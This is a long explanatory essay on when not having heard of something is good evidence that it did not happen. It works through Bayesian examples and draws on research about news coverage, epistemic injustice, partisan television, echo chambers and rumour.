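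Victorian geologists argued in this way. Brewer reports that in 1895 Thomas Sheppard credited the motto about absence of evidence to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell argued from an absence himself. Some of his colleagues thought that the sea had once covered the land, and that melting ice drifting on it had dropped the foreign boulders found there. Bell answered that a sea at that level would have left traces "in innumerable localities all over the country". Any one trace might have disappeared, he argued, but others would have been found, so their almost complete absence was strong evidence that the sea had never been there.

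The calculation works only if the sources are independent, meaning that one paper missing the story doesn't make the others more likely to miss it. Suppose instead that the rumour concerns a fault in a make of lift, and that all ten papers will learn of it only if the manufacturer announces it. The chance of an announcement is 0.3. If every paper would print it, *c* is 0.3 whether someone reads one paper or ten. If each paper has only an even chance of printing it, *c* is 0.15 with one paper and almost 0.3 with ten, but no number of papers will raise it above 0.3. A single inspector with a 0.3 chance of finding and publishing the fault without the manufacturer's help would raise *c* to about 0.5.

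It isn't always obvious whether sources share a step. The geologist Robert Stern, for example, argues that the present round of plate tectonics began within about the last billion years, because three kinds of rock that form when plates collide or slide under one another are almost entirely missing from earlier times. He argues that erosion can't have removed much of the older rock, since it should affect the three kinds differently, yet their quantities rise and fall together over time. Brewer points out that some other process could have destroyed all three equally, in which case geologists would have one missing record rather than three separate ones.

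The same question arises about scientists themselves. *Realism and the absence of rivals* (2017) is about how likely an accepted theory is to have an equally well-supported rival that nobody has thought of. According to the paper, this depends on how scientific communities are organised as well as on how long ago scientists accepted the theory. If every laboratory in a field trained its staff the same way, the failure of a hundred laboratories to think of a rival would be weaker evidence that none exists than if their training had varied.

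When many papers depend on one company, it also matters why the company is quiet. The formula treats silence as certain if *p* is false. This is reasonable for reporters who have no story, but wrong for a manufacturer who has been asked about the fault, because an innocent firm will usually deny it. Suppose that a firm with sound lifts would deny the fault with probability 0.8 and otherwise refuse to comment, and that a firm with faulty lifts would admit it with probability 0.3 and otherwise refuse to comment, since lying could land it in court. A refusal is then 3.5 times as likely from the firm with the fault (0.7 against 0.2), and it raises a 10% suspicion to about 28%.

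People do seem to reason this way. Young and colleagues gave 325 people short dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether the government's tax reforms had worked. They modelled politicians as wanting to claim success but preferring silence to a lie when lying has serious consequences. Participants took the silence as a sign that the reforms had failed, and as a stronger sign when the politician was the finance minister or when the question was asked in a parliament where lying was illegal. The model accounted for 98% of the variation among the eight average answers. Eight averages are not many, but the reasoning is sound. It applies only if the audience knows that the question was asked.

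### Not knowing how good the sources are

So far *c* has been a known number, but the person who relies on a silence is usually unsure of it, and sometimes he has no way to tell that it is low. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* describes Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s. He overhears a co-worker saying that the police keep stopping black drivers in his neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. Jim decides that this is false, because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. In the example the co-worker is right, and Jim would not have heard about the stops because racial injustice has affected what his sources find and report.

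Suppose Jim starts out giving his co-worker's claim a 10% chance of being true. He is 80% confident that his paper covers such things well (*c* = 0.95) and allows a 20% chance that it never covers them (*c* = 0). The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.76, so the silence lowers the claim's probability from 10% to about 2.6%. If he had been sure that his paper covers such things well, the probability would have fallen to about 0.55%. The one-in-five chance that the paper is useless therefore makes the claim almost five times as likely.

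Because of this doubt, the silence could not reduce the odds that the story is true to less than a fifth of what they were, even if the paper never missed anything when it covered such things. Reading nine more papers would not help if the same prejudice kept the story out of all of them.

Jim might still learn something from how long the silence has lasted. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance each month that the Detroit police do something a good paper would report as unjust treatment of black residents. The chance of fifty months without such a story is then under 1% if his paper covers these things well, and 100% if it never covers them. So if he started with a 20% suspicion that his paper never covers them, four years without such a story should raise it to about 97%, unless he was badly wrong about the police. In a city of more than a million people, seeing no complaints about the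 police should worry a reader more than seeing an occasional one. But Jim can only reason this way if his 10% estimate comes from somewhere other than the paper.

### Where the confidence comes from

A person who says "I would have heard" may be confident mostly because of what he already believed. The table shows how likely a claim remains after a silence, for three starting probabilities.

| Coverage probability (*c*) | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
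|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.55% | 0.05% |

Someone who thinks a claim is 1% likely to be true and has poor sources ends up at 0.7% after hearing nothing. Someone who starts at 50% and has excellent sources ends up at 5%. The first person is far more confident that the claim is false, although the silence gave him almost no evidence. One way to check how much confidence comes from silence is to imagine having spent the past month on a boat without a radio. Most people would step ashore still almost certain that the Eiffel Tower was standing, because towers rarely fall down. Hearing no news of a collapse adds to that confidence, but they would have had most of it anyway.

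Goldberg's friend, who denied that world poverty had fallen, relied on sources that had barely covered the subject, so 0.3 is probably a generous value for *c*. If he had been undecided to begin with, their silence should have lowered his probability that poverty had fallen from 50% to 41%, which is still too high for a confident denial. He must already have been fairly sure that poverty was not falling, and the news he pointed to as his reason could not have produced that confidence.

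People may easily overlook a starting point in this way. In an experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read dialogues in which one person tries to convince another, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be afterwards. Changing the source from passers-by in a television street interview to a research body raised the average rating from 3.21 to 5.58. Changing the listener's earlier opinion from "sort of believed" to "fairly convinced" raised it only from 4.32 to 4.47. The two descriptions of the listener are similar, so the wording may partly explain the small effect. Even so, the result fits the friend, who talked at length about his sources but didn't mention what he had thought before.

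### Measuring and guessing

The chance of seeing a published report is the easiest number in *c* to measure. A reader can pick twenty stories at random from last month's paper and count how many he already knew. The chance of publication takes more work, but he can estimate it from a list of facts compiled outside the newspaper. If the prison inspectorate issued forty critical reports and the local paper mentioned ten, the chance is about a quarter for facts of that kind.

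The chance that a fact would have been discovered is usually a guess, because nobody has a list of undiscovered facts. A thorough search of a few places sometimes helps. If inspectors spend a month in each of five prisons, they can count how many of the abuses they find were previously unknown. In other cases, people learn of a missed fact only by accident. The coelacanth, a large fish, is missing from the fossil record after the Cretaceous period, so biologists long believed it had died out then. In 1938 somebody caught a live one off South Africa.

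The starting probability can come from records if the event is common, such as the sale of a footballer. For beatings in a particular prison, it is mostly guesswork. A reader can partly check whether several sources share a weakness by tracing how many of the stories in ten newspapers began as the same press release, but nobody can look up the chance that all ten share a prejudice.

A person also cannot get *c* from the silence itself. Kallestrup (2016), in *Knowing from not knowing*, holds that someone can gain knowledge from ignorance if he knows independently that he would have known had things been otherwise. A reader might conclude that a prison is well run because he has read nothing bad about it, and then trust his newspaper's coverage of prisons because it fits that conclusion. He would have no independent reason for either belief.

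Brewer thinks scientists should sometimes treat an absence as evidence even where they had little chance of finding anything. Rocks from the Earth's deep past seldom survive, so on a strict calculation geologists could nearly ignore the gaps in the record. Brewer defends taking the gaps seriously because it pushes geologists to test their assumptions, such as whether erosion was the same in every period. That is a good reason to do research, but it does not make the conclusion more probable. The man who heard the rumour about the prison can follow the same advice without changing his 7%, by ringing the newspaper to ask when a reporter last went inside.

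## Whether the news would report it and you would see it

People who say they would have heard about something usually mean that the news would have reported it, but whether it would have depends a great deal on the fact. In early 2010 the city manager of Bell, a poor city of fewer than 40,000 people near Los Angeles, earned almost $800,000 a year, about twice as much as the American president. A resident who heard this as a rumour would probably have dismissed it, thinking that the papers would surely have reported such a salary. They did not report it until July, after *Los Angeles Times* reporters investigating the troubles of a neighbouring city asked to see Bell's contracts.

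Nearly everything else supported the resident's inference. The contracts were public records, the story was good enough to win the newspaper a Pulitzer Prize, and hardly anybody in Bell could have missed it once it appeared. So the chance of publication and the chance of his seeing the story were both close to 1. But no newspaper regularly sent a reporter to Bell's council meetings, so the chance that anyone would find out was low, which kept the coverage probability *c* low too.

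Fewer reporters attend such meetings every year. Researchers at Northwestern University's journalism school reported in 2025 that almost 40% of the American local newspapers that existed in 2005 had gone, and that more than 200 counties had no local news source. Readers notice when a paper closes, but they may not notice when a surviving paper sacks most of its reporters and fills its pages with agency stories, because it still arrives every morning. In a Pew Research Center survey in 2024, 63% of American adults thought that their local news outlets were doing well financially. The question was about money, but people who think their paper is doing well have little reason to suspect that nobody is covering the council.

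Suppose a man's local paper had a 0.9 chance of finding and printing a council scandal when he was forty, but has a 0.1 chance now that he is sixty. He still reads every page. He hears a rumour of a scandal that he thinks is 10% likely to be true, and the paper doesn't report it. If he relies on the old figure, he will lower his estimate to about 1%, but with the new figure he should lower it only to about 9%. He learned what to expect from the paper by reading it for years, as Goldberg thinks people should, but the paper has changed since.

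### What editors count as news

Some facts, such as rainfall figures, are known to every newsroom and go unreported on most days even though nobody is hiding them. In *What is Newsworthy?*, Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) worked out when a well-meaning broadcaster should report such a fact and compared the answer with what American television did.

In their model, the broadcaster knows the fact and the viewer does not. Reporting it takes airtime from other stories. A viewer who sees the report acts on the truth, while one who doesn't acts on what he already expected. So the broadcaster should report the fact when the viewer would lose more by acting on the old expectation than the airtime is worth. For example, someone who expects a dry day and gets one loses nothing by missing the forecast.

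Armona and colleagues prove that a broadcaster who follows this rule will be more likely to report a fact the higher it comes out on some "proper scoring rule". Statisticians use these formulas to grade forecasts, and they design them so that forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. Here the formula measures how far the fact departs from what people expected. Many formulas qualify, and the one that Armona and colleagues chose is the continuous ranked probability score:

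score = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ ω])² dx

F(x) is the probability people gave to the value being *x* or lower, ω is the actual value, and the bracketed term is 1 when *x* is at least ω and 0 otherwise. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the probability people gave to the event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event happens, the score is 0.98 when people thought it 1% likely and 0.01 when they thought it 90% likely.

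They searched summaries of the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC from September 1968 to December 2013 by keyword for reports on the stock market, unemployment, rain, and American military deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, though for some topics they used only part of the period. For each topic they estimated from past figures what people would have expected on a given day, and scored what happened. On all four topics, broadcasts were more likely to mention the subject on days with high scores. Some of the formula's odder predictions also held. For example, when the stock market was turbulent, broadcasts covered large movements less often than in calm times, and small movements more often.

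The score works better for some topics than others, though. In an earlier draft, Armona and colleagues compared it with a flexible statistical model that could use the figures and the expectations in any way that helped. The score achieved 98% of the flexible model's improvement over a constant guess for the stock market, 60% for deaths in Iraq, 41% for unemployment, and only 19% for rain. So surprise accounts for almost everything that can be predicted from the figures about when television covers the market, but much less of what can be predicted about coverage of rain, perhaps because a flood in one state barely moves the national average.

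If editors choose stories even roughly by surprise, silence is mostly evidence that nothing has departed from what they think readers already expect. Suppose guards at a prison beat somebody on nine days out of ten, and everyone in the local newsroom knows it. By the formula, a beating scores 0.01 and a day without one scores 0.81, so the latter would be the story. A newcomer who assumes that prisons are peaceful would hear nothing about the beatings and go on assuming it. Slow changes, such as the fall in world poverty, also score low, because each day's figure is close to the previous day's.

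Surprise may also explain some of editors' reputed preference for bad news. Armona and colleagues found that broadcasts were 5.4 percentage points more likely to mention unemployment when it had risen. But increases in unemployment tend to be larger than decreases, and therefore more surprising. After adjusting for surprise, the gap shrank to 2.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Likewise, broadcasts were 10 points more likely to mention American deaths in Iraq than in Afghanistan, but the difference vanished when the researchers compared equally surprising days.

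This makes the networks look somewhat less biased, but a person relying on silence needs the raw difference, whatever caused it. Suppose that a network mentions half of the unemployment announcements that report no increase. It would then mention about 55% of those that report one. A viewer with no other source who hears nothing on the day should lower the odds of an increase by only about a tenth. Silence is weak evidence here even though the government publishes the figure on a date that every newsroom knows in advance.

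When viewers in the model hear nothing, they go on believing what they believed before. Armona and colleagues assumed this partly because it makes the theory easier to test, and partly because experiments have found that many people fail to draw inferences from silence. In the earlier draft they also tried viewers who do draw them, and the model's predictions tended, if anything, to get worse. That is weak evidence about viewers, since the model predicts what broadcasters do, but it suggests that editors don't choose stories by considering what their audience will conclude from the ones they leave out.

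The model also assumes that the broadcaster already knows the fact. This is reasonable for the four topics, because an exchange or a government office publishes the numbers. But nobody publishes a daily count of prison beatings, so a reporter has to hear about them from someone and believe the account.

### Witnesses whom reporters do not believe

Jim, the white industrial worker in 1980s Detroit who rejected a co-worker's story about the police stopping black drivers, could fairly assume that the *Detroit Free Press* had reporters covering the police. According to *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, his inference fails because those reporters don't believe the people who know. Bayruns García calls the result "coverage-reliance ignorance". A person has it when she draws a false or unjustified conclusion from silence because she wrongly believes that her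 sources would promptly tell her about such matters, and injustice is what makes those sources unreliable.

Thomas, a fictional Philadelphian of the 1700s, reaches a true but unjustified conclusion. He hears that settlers attacked a Native American village two months ago, and he rejects the story because he thinks the *Pennsylvania Gazette* would have reported it. He is right that there was no attack. But newspapers of the time rarely reported settlers' violence, although it was common, so he would have been just as confident if the story had been true.

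Bayruns García describes two ways in which racial injustice can keep a story from Jim. The first is prejudice in the newsroom. Michael, a black man in Detroit, tells a reporter how the police treat black drivers. She finds him unconvincing because of a prejudice she may not know she has, and she doesn't investigate. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this kind of disbelief testimonial injustice. Others who expect to be disbelieved may say less than they know, or not ring the newspaper at all. The people most likely to know about the stops are the drivers who are stopped, and a prejudiced reporter is least likely to believe them.

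The second is money. Black-owned newspapers have been more likely to report racial injustice but have had less capital. *Freedom's Journal*, published in New York from 1827 to 1829, answered claims in the *New-York Evening Post* that slaves on Southern plantations were mostly contented. In Memphis in 1892, Ida B. Wells's *Free Speech* disputed the widespread belief that the black men lynched for rape were guilty. A paper with little money reaches fewer newsstands, advertises less and looks cheaper. If Jim comes across one, he may leave it on the stand, reasoning that if it were any good he would have seen it elsewhere. This inference from absence fails because of the same injustice as the one about the police.

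According to Bayruns García, either cause alone could keep Jim ignorant, even if society fixed the other. This is correct for a single newspaper, but Jim can read two. Suppose that the *Free Press* has a 0.2 chance of bringing him the story. A black-owned paper has a 0.9 chance of printing it, but Jim has only a 0.05 chance of seeing that paper. If the two are independent, *c* is about 0.24. It would rise to about 0.9 if the *Free Press* alone improved to 0.9, or if Jim instead subscribed to the black-owned paper. Either change would be nearly enough, though Jim has no obvious reason to subscribe.

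The Detroit case is also invented, and the setting is an awkward choice because by the mid-1980s the city had a black majority and a black mayor, Coleman Young, who had first won office by campaigning against police brutality. Bayruns García supposes that the *Free Press* would have missed the story, but whether it would have is a question for historians. The *Pennsylvania Gazette* is a stronger example.

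This kind of ignorance involves injustice by definition. Bayruns García allows that prejudice over gender, religion or sexual orientation could have the same effect as racial prejudice, but reporters and experts disbelieve witnesses for other reasons too. In 1826 the French naval officer Jules Dumont d'Urville reported waves more than thirty metres high in the Indian Ocean, and the physicist François Arago ridiculed him. For most of the following 170 years sailors told similar stories and oceanographers doubted them, until an instrument on a Norwegian gas platform recorded a wave of about 26 metres on New Year's Day 1995. The witnesses seemed unreliable because their claim seemed impossible, not because of prejudice against naval officers. Someone who dismissed giant waves in 1950 because scientists had never confirmed one was making the same mistake as Jim.

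Disbelief isn't necessary either. In Bell, no reporter was there to hear a witness, so nobody doubted one. Coverage-reliance ignorance is therefore best understood as one form of a more general failure, in which people wrongly expect their sources to tell them about a subject.

Injustice tends to make the causes of silence occur together. The prejudice that makes one reporter doubt Michael probably affects reporters at other papers, and it also makes Jim doubt the co-worker who could have corrected him. Jim is then about as unlikely as Victoria's twin to discover what his newspaper leaves out. By contrast, an oceanographer who doubts a sailor's report of a wave can check it with a gauge, without anyone having to trust the sailor.

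Jim might defend himself by saying that he relied on the *Free Press* for news, and that it is reliable about news in general. Bayruns García treats this as a version of the generality problem and replies with José Medina's idea of "meta-blindness", a person's blindness to his own blindness. Jim cannot see that a good newspaper might be bad about one subject. That may explain why he feels no doubt, but it doesn't settle how broadly he should define the subject. One practical answer is to group facts by who would have to tell the reporter. Football results and police stops are both "Detroit news", but reporters get the results from a public scoreboard and hear about the stops from men they may not believe. The paper's record on football is therefore very weak evidence of how well it covers police stops.

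### A month of the other channel

A story can be widely reported and still miss a particular person because of what he chooses to watch. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two American political scientists, ran an experiment on this in 2020. Picot interviewed them about their method in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. They used records from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative cable channel, and hardly any of its rivals CNN and MSNBC. They then recruited people willing to watch some CNN for pay.

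Broockman and Kalla paid 304 of their 763 participants $15 an hour to watch CNN, and the other 459 were a control group with no such offer, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. The payments ran from 31 August to 25 September, two months before a presidential election, while Donald Trump was president. To check that people were watching, the researchers set quizzes about the programmes, and the paid group got an average of 12.4 of 15 questions right. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week, according to Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*.

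The two channels had covered different subjects that month. In the researchers' word counts, quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, CNN devoted 21,244 words to Trump's failures to protect people from COVID-19, and Fox devoted 2,086. On the severity of the disease, CNN's count was 10,251 and Fox's was 709. Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering", meaning that a channel reports selectively according to whether the information helps its side. CNN did it too, and Kalla said so on CNN, as CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) recounts. His example was the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and Arab states that Trump counted as a success, which Fox had covered about fifteen times as much as CNN.

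Three days after the payments stopped, the researchers surveyed everyone. People who had watched CNN were less likely to believe that Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against the virus at its rallies, or that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes. They were more likely to believe that other countries had contained the pandemic better. They were also 13 points less likely to expect Black Lives Matter activists to shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won. Their opinion of Trump fell a little, by three points on a rating scale, but the switch had no detectable effect on how they voted. Their views on race, climate change and policing hardly changed.

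Two months later, most participants had gone back to their old viewing habits and, Lempinen reports, almost completely to their old opinions. Broockman and Kalla first reported these results in a 2022 working paper, and the *Journal of Politics* published the article in 2025, according to PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. Broockman and Kalla acknowledge that people who agree to watch a rival channel for money may differ from those who refuse, and that some of the paid group may have recorded Fox and watched it later. If many did, the true effect of switching is probably larger.

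The results are good evidence that viewers of one partisan channel can miss facts that viewers of the other would know, and that they can learn those facts when told. Word counts don't translate directly into a probability of coverage, though. Two thousand words on Trump's handling of the virus is still some coverage, and a devoted viewer might have heard all of it.

The experiment did not test reasoning from silence directly. The paid group may have changed their minds because they learned new things from CNN. The researchers didn't ask what people concluded from hearing nothing, and a Fox viewer who had never heard of a failure might have had no opinion about it rather than denying it. The closest survey item was "If Donald Trump did something bad, Fox News would discuss it." This is almost Goldberg's truth-to-testimony conditional, but it leaves out whether the viewer would see the report.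 The paid group disagreed with the item more, by 0.20 of a standard deviation, which is roughly enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile of disagreement to the 58th.

So a month of CNN made them somewhat less confident that Fox would tell them. We don't know whether they then relied less on Fox's silence. An experimenter could find out by asking both groups about a Trump scandal that neither channel had mentioned. If the people who had watched CNN were less sure that it hadn't happened, they would have learned some facts and also learned to discount silence.

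In *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) estimate from viewing records that about 15% of Americans watch more than eight hours of partisan television a month. According to PoliSciData's summary, relatively few of those who share their channel's politics also watch channels from the other side. Their sources can form an epistemic bubble, in which relevant voices are missing, without anyone having planned it.

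A larger number of people barely follow the news at all. Trexler (2026), in *The Unequal Challenge of Learning from Under-Informative News*, writes that few people now go to news outlets directly, while many come across political news incidentally, on social media or through aggregators. Outlets depend on their direct customers for revenue and mainly give those customers what they want. So someone who sees news only incidentally depends on choices editors made for other people, and then on whatever selects the stories in his feed.

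People who only come across news incidentally can still rely on silence about very big stories. Suppose a woman notices three headlines a day. If a new war takes up 30 of every 100 headlines, she has about a one in three chance of missing it on the first day and less than a one in a thousand chance of missing it for a week. If a council scandal takes up one headline in a hundred for a single day, she has about a 3% chance of seeing it, though she may be just as sure that she would have heard about it.

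### Which facts make the news

Silence from the press is most informative about events that are sudden, visible, simple and of wide interest, and whose witnesses are free to speak. If a ferry capsized at noon in a large city's harbour, thousands of people would see it and could talk about it, a reporter could describe it in one sentence, and newsrooms across the country would carry it within the hour. Anyone with a working phone who had heard nothing by evening could be almost certain that it hadn't happened.

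Silence is weaker evidence in other cases. If cuts to maintenance make the company's ferries slightly less safe each year, there is no single event to report. If a cargo boat sinks at night, far from shore, with nobody nearby, the first sign may be that it fails to arrive. If the fault lies in how the company calculates the stability of a loaded ferry, a reporter who learns of it might need a naval architect to explain it, and her editor might reasonably prefer a story that readers will finish. On a remote lake, the only people who would care might be a few hundred villagers whose newspaper closed ten years ago.

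The features can partly make up for one another. A story of wide interest attracts more reporters, which gives a hidden fact more chances to come out. Witnesses' freedom to talk is harder to make up for when few people saw what happened. If a crowded ferry capsizes, the company can threaten its crew with dismissal, but the passengers will talk. If the ferry nearly capsizes but rights itself, the passengers may remember only a rough crossing, and only the crew may know how close it was.

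## Using silence to dismiss someone who says otherwise

Suppose that a deckhand, Rosa, tells a friend that her ferry nearly capsized last Tuesday. He says that it can't have, because he would have heard about it. Taken literally, his premise "I have not heard" is false, since Rosa has just told him. Yet people often give this reply, and they are often right to, so "heard" must mean heard from someone other than the person they are answering.

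The silence must be that of people other than the speaker and anyone only repeating what she said. Rosa's friend means that he would have heard from somebody else, so his reply depends on how likely the news was to reach him without her. For a ferry that righted itself at night, that wasn't very likely. Axel Gelfert's requirement that evidence must have spread beyond whoever first found it matters here, because if only Rosa and four shipmates know what happened, and none of them talked before tonight, everyone else would be just as quiet whether or not the ferry nearly sank.

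The reply also fails if the hearer relies on the speaker for such news. The parent who follows Madonna's life through a daughter can't say "I would have heard" when the daughter comes to breakfast in tears with the news, because the parent would have heard it from her.

Someone who argues from silence can discount too many of the people who speak up. Suppose a churchgoer hears from another member that the treasurer has been stealing, and replies that nobody trustworthy has said so. When a second member says it, and then the auditor, he decides that they can't be trustworthy either, because they believe it. His premise would now hold whether or not the treasurer stole, so it is no evidence of innocence. He has to decide whose silence counts before he finds out what they say. If he would have named the auditor last year as someone who would tell him about a theft, he can't dismiss her now because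 she reported one.

### How the reply ends a conversation

Catherine Hundleby, a philosopher of argument, looks at how the reply affects a discussion. In *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* she treats Goldberg's account as a special case of Douglas Walton's view of how arguments properly end. A University of Windsor (2018) notice of her talk on the subject describes Goldberg's and Walton's accounts as independent of each other.

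A railway timetable lists every train, so a traveller who finds no 4.15 in it can conclude that there isn't one. Information that is complete in this way is "closed", but most of what people know is not. Walton thinks people can still close a question for practical purposes by arguing about it properly. One person makes a claim and the other asks questions. When neither has anything useful to add, they may presume the matter settled until something new turns up. Walton accepts "if it were true, we would know" as a reasonable step in such an argument, but the other side may ask questions such as how far anyone has searched and who has to prove what.

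Hundleby puts the reply from coverage at the limit of this view, because it closes the question with hardly any discussion. She thinks the dismissal is also justified in part by a hypothetical thought that the two people share. If a tourist says that the Eiffel Tower fell down on Monday and his wife says that they would have heard, he can imagine the tower falling, see that she is right and drop the subject. Rosa does not share her friend's thought, because she can easily imagine a ferry nearly capsizing without the news reaching him. She believes that this is what happened. So if Hundleby is right about what the reply depends on, the friend has not yet closed the question and still has to explain who would have told him.

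Rosa's friend might win the argument and be worse off for it. Hundleby mentions a talk by the philosopher Daniel Cohen on how the loser of an argument can learn the most. If Rosa gives up because she can't prove her story, her friend will go on believing what he did before.

Theorists of argument disagree about whether such reasoning is ever acceptable. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) reports that Walton counts some arguments from ignorance as reasonable, while the Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst insist that they are fallacies. The disagreement is probably smaller than it sounds. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst object to treating an opponent's failure to defend a claim as proof that it is false, and Hundleby notes that Walton objects to this too. Rosa's friend may presume that she is mistaken, but her failure to convince him doesn't prove it.

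The word "usually" causes a separate problem. Hundleby reports that Walton rejects the step from "if A, then usually B" to "if not B, then usually not A". Men usually don't have beards, but it doesn't follow that a person with a beard is usually not a man. Similarly, "if the old ferries had faults, I would usually have heard" doesn't imply "I haven't heard, so they probably have none". Suppose the ferries are so old that faults are 95% likely before anyone considers the news, and that the coverage probability *c* is 0.8. Silence then lowers the odds of faults from 19:1 to 3.8:1, still a 79% chance. So the everyday version of the inference can fail badly for someone who starts with good reason to think the claim true.

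### The paradox of dogmatism

Some hearers go further and refuse to consider anything the speaker says. A puzzle that Gilbert Harman published in 1973, and credited to Saul Kripke, seems to allow this. If Victoria knows that Canada has not declared war, she knows that any evidence that it has is misleading. She should not let misleading evidence sway her, so she should ignore all evidence that Canada has declared war. Each step seems plausible, but the argument would let anyone who knows something ignore all evidence against it.

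Harman answers that people can lose knowledge when they get new evidence. Victoria may know at ten o'clock that there is no war, and a muttered rumour probably doesn't change that. If at eleven she sees the consulate's staff burning papers in the street, she no longer knows it, even if there is no war and the fire has an innocent explanation. She was right at ten that any evidence of a war would be misleading, but once she sees the fire, she no longer has the knowledge that gave her a reason to ignore such evidence.

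Knowledge from silence is especially easy to lose like this, because there are two ways to lose it. The burning papers are evidence of a war. If a colleague instead tells Victoria that the government has taken over the newspapers, she may learn little about Canada, but she loses her reason for relying on what the newspapers leave out.

In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Michael Veber treats the paradox as a problem about how to conduct an inquiry and answers it with a policy of "following the argument wherever it leads". For Rosa's friend, that would presumably mean hearing her out. This is a good policy for a dinner conversation, but nobody has time to follow every argument, and many people could not judge where a technical one led. *When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* therefore defends laypeople who reject a conspiracy theory that reliable sources contradict, even if they can't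 answer the arguments for it. Few laypeople know enough physics, for example, to assess the theory that explosives brought down the World Trade Center. The paper claims only that they are permitted to reject such theories, and accepts that strong contrary evidence could remove that permission.

This defence relies mostly on what reliable sources have said, but also partly on their silence. News reports say that Al Qaeda carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, but not that President Bush deliberately let them happen. Readers would need to know about that idea if it deserved to be taken seriously, so by leaving it out the reporters imply that it is false. This silence is close to ordinary testimony because the reporters have spoken about the subject. By contrast, no newspaper has written about Rosa's ferry, so none has implied anything about it.

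Silence is also a poor answer to a theory that predicts it. If conspirators had hidden everything perfectly, nobody would have heard, and *c* would be zero. *When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* maintains that we know there is no perfectly hidden plot to make the public believe that Lincoln was a Republican, even though we would also believe there was none if one existed. That seems right, but the knowledge must rest on how improbable the plot was to begin with. "I would have heard" counts against a conspiracy theory only if the person saying it can explain why the secret would have leaked.

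### Inside a bubble

Jim, in Detroit, mistakenly thought he would have read about the police stops, while Victoria correctly thought she would have read about a war. Each trusted a good newspaper, had read it, and remembered no such story, so Jim felt no less justified than Victoria.

Philosophers often describe Jim's situation as an epistemic bubble. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes this from an echo chamber, whose members have learned to distrust all outsiders. Pollock's *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance* reports that Nguyen thinks bubbles are relatively easy to shatter. One would expect this, because someone who merely lacks information needs only to receive it.

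Jim did receive it, though, and rejected it because his newspaper hadn't reported it. The reply from coverage can therefore make a bubble nearly as hard to leave as an echo chamber. People inside who trust their own sources can dismiss what outsiders tell them, even if nobody has taught them to think badly of outsiders.

*Arguments from Ignorance, Coverage, and Bubbles* (Bondy, 2026) examines the uses and limits of such arguments, with particular attention to the problem of bubbles, and also discusses the paradox of dogmatism. Bubbles and dogmatism make each other worse. A man who is sure that a claim is false ignores the person who makes it, and that person may have been his only evidence that his sources leave things out.

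A numerical example shows how much evidence Jim discards by dismissing his co-worker. Suppose again that Jim starts by giving the story a 10% chance of being true, and that he allows a 20% chance that the *Free Press* never covers such things. If it does cover them, *c* is 0.95. Suppose also that the co-worker is ten times as likely to tell this story if it is true as if it is false. Given both the co-worker's story and the paper's silence, Jim should now think the story about 21% likely. He should also raise his estimate that the paper never covers such things from 20% to 33%. If the paper does cover police stops, the co-worker is probably wrong, but if it ignores them, that would explain why Jim has never read the story his co-worker tells.

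The conversation has doubled the odds Jim gives to his suspicion of the *Free Press*, from 1:4 to 1:2. A second story, about a different stop and from a man who has never met the first, would raise them to 1:1, and a third such story would raise them to 2:1. But if Jim dismisses each man and forgets the conversation, he meets the next man with the same 20% suspicion, and he could hear twenty such stories without learning anything about his newspaper.

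People who want to know whether they are in a bubble could keep track of the claims they dismiss and who made them. If Jim has rejected claims from all sorts of people about all sorts of things, those claims were probably ordinary mistakes. But if most came from black drivers and were about the police, he should wonder whether his newspaper ever hears from black drivers. Such a pattern isn't conclusive, because groups can also share false beliefs. He could settle some cases by asking for a name and a date and looking for the court record. Goldberg's friend could have settled the matter in a few minutes with published poverty statistics.

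A talk at the AAP (2026) conference, a meeting of philosophers from Australia and New Zealand, acknowledged that a bubble can benefit its members when it gives them more access to true information, and asked how anyone could get this benefit. Someone who reads only one excellent newspaper may well believe fewer falsehoods than someone who reads everything. But they would have to check the newspaper against something outside it to know it was excellent.

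### Rumour where the news is poor

The reply is harshest against rumour, which has no official backing. Cardiff University's *The Epistemology of Rumours* (2024) describes rumours as the ultimate form of peer testimony, which people share with friends and neighbours but not with their priests or professors. In 2013, Gelfert argued that where official sources have poor coverage, rumours may carry information that people could not get any other way. He therefore suggested a trade-off between trusting official sources to report whatever matters and trusting rumour.

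The formula for silence explains much of this. When *c* is 0.95, silence divides the odds of a claim by 20, so a rumour has to be more than 20 times as likely to circulate if it is true as if it is false to make the claim more probable than it was before. When *c* is 0.1, silence reduces the odds by only a tenth, and a rumour that is slightly more likely to circulate if it is true can make up for that. But poor coverage only removes an objection to rumours. It doesn't make them accurate, and where newspapers print little, nobody corrects the false ones.

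During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2013–2016, people passed on both true and false rumours. Cardiff University reports that there were rumours of strange deaths long before patients started arriving for care. There were also rumours that medics were stealing bodies to sell the parts, which led people to keep sick relatives at home. A villager who dismissed every rumour by saying that the government would have announced it would have been wrong about the deaths. He would have been right about the medics, but only by luck, because a government whose medics were selling bodies would be unlikely to announce that either.

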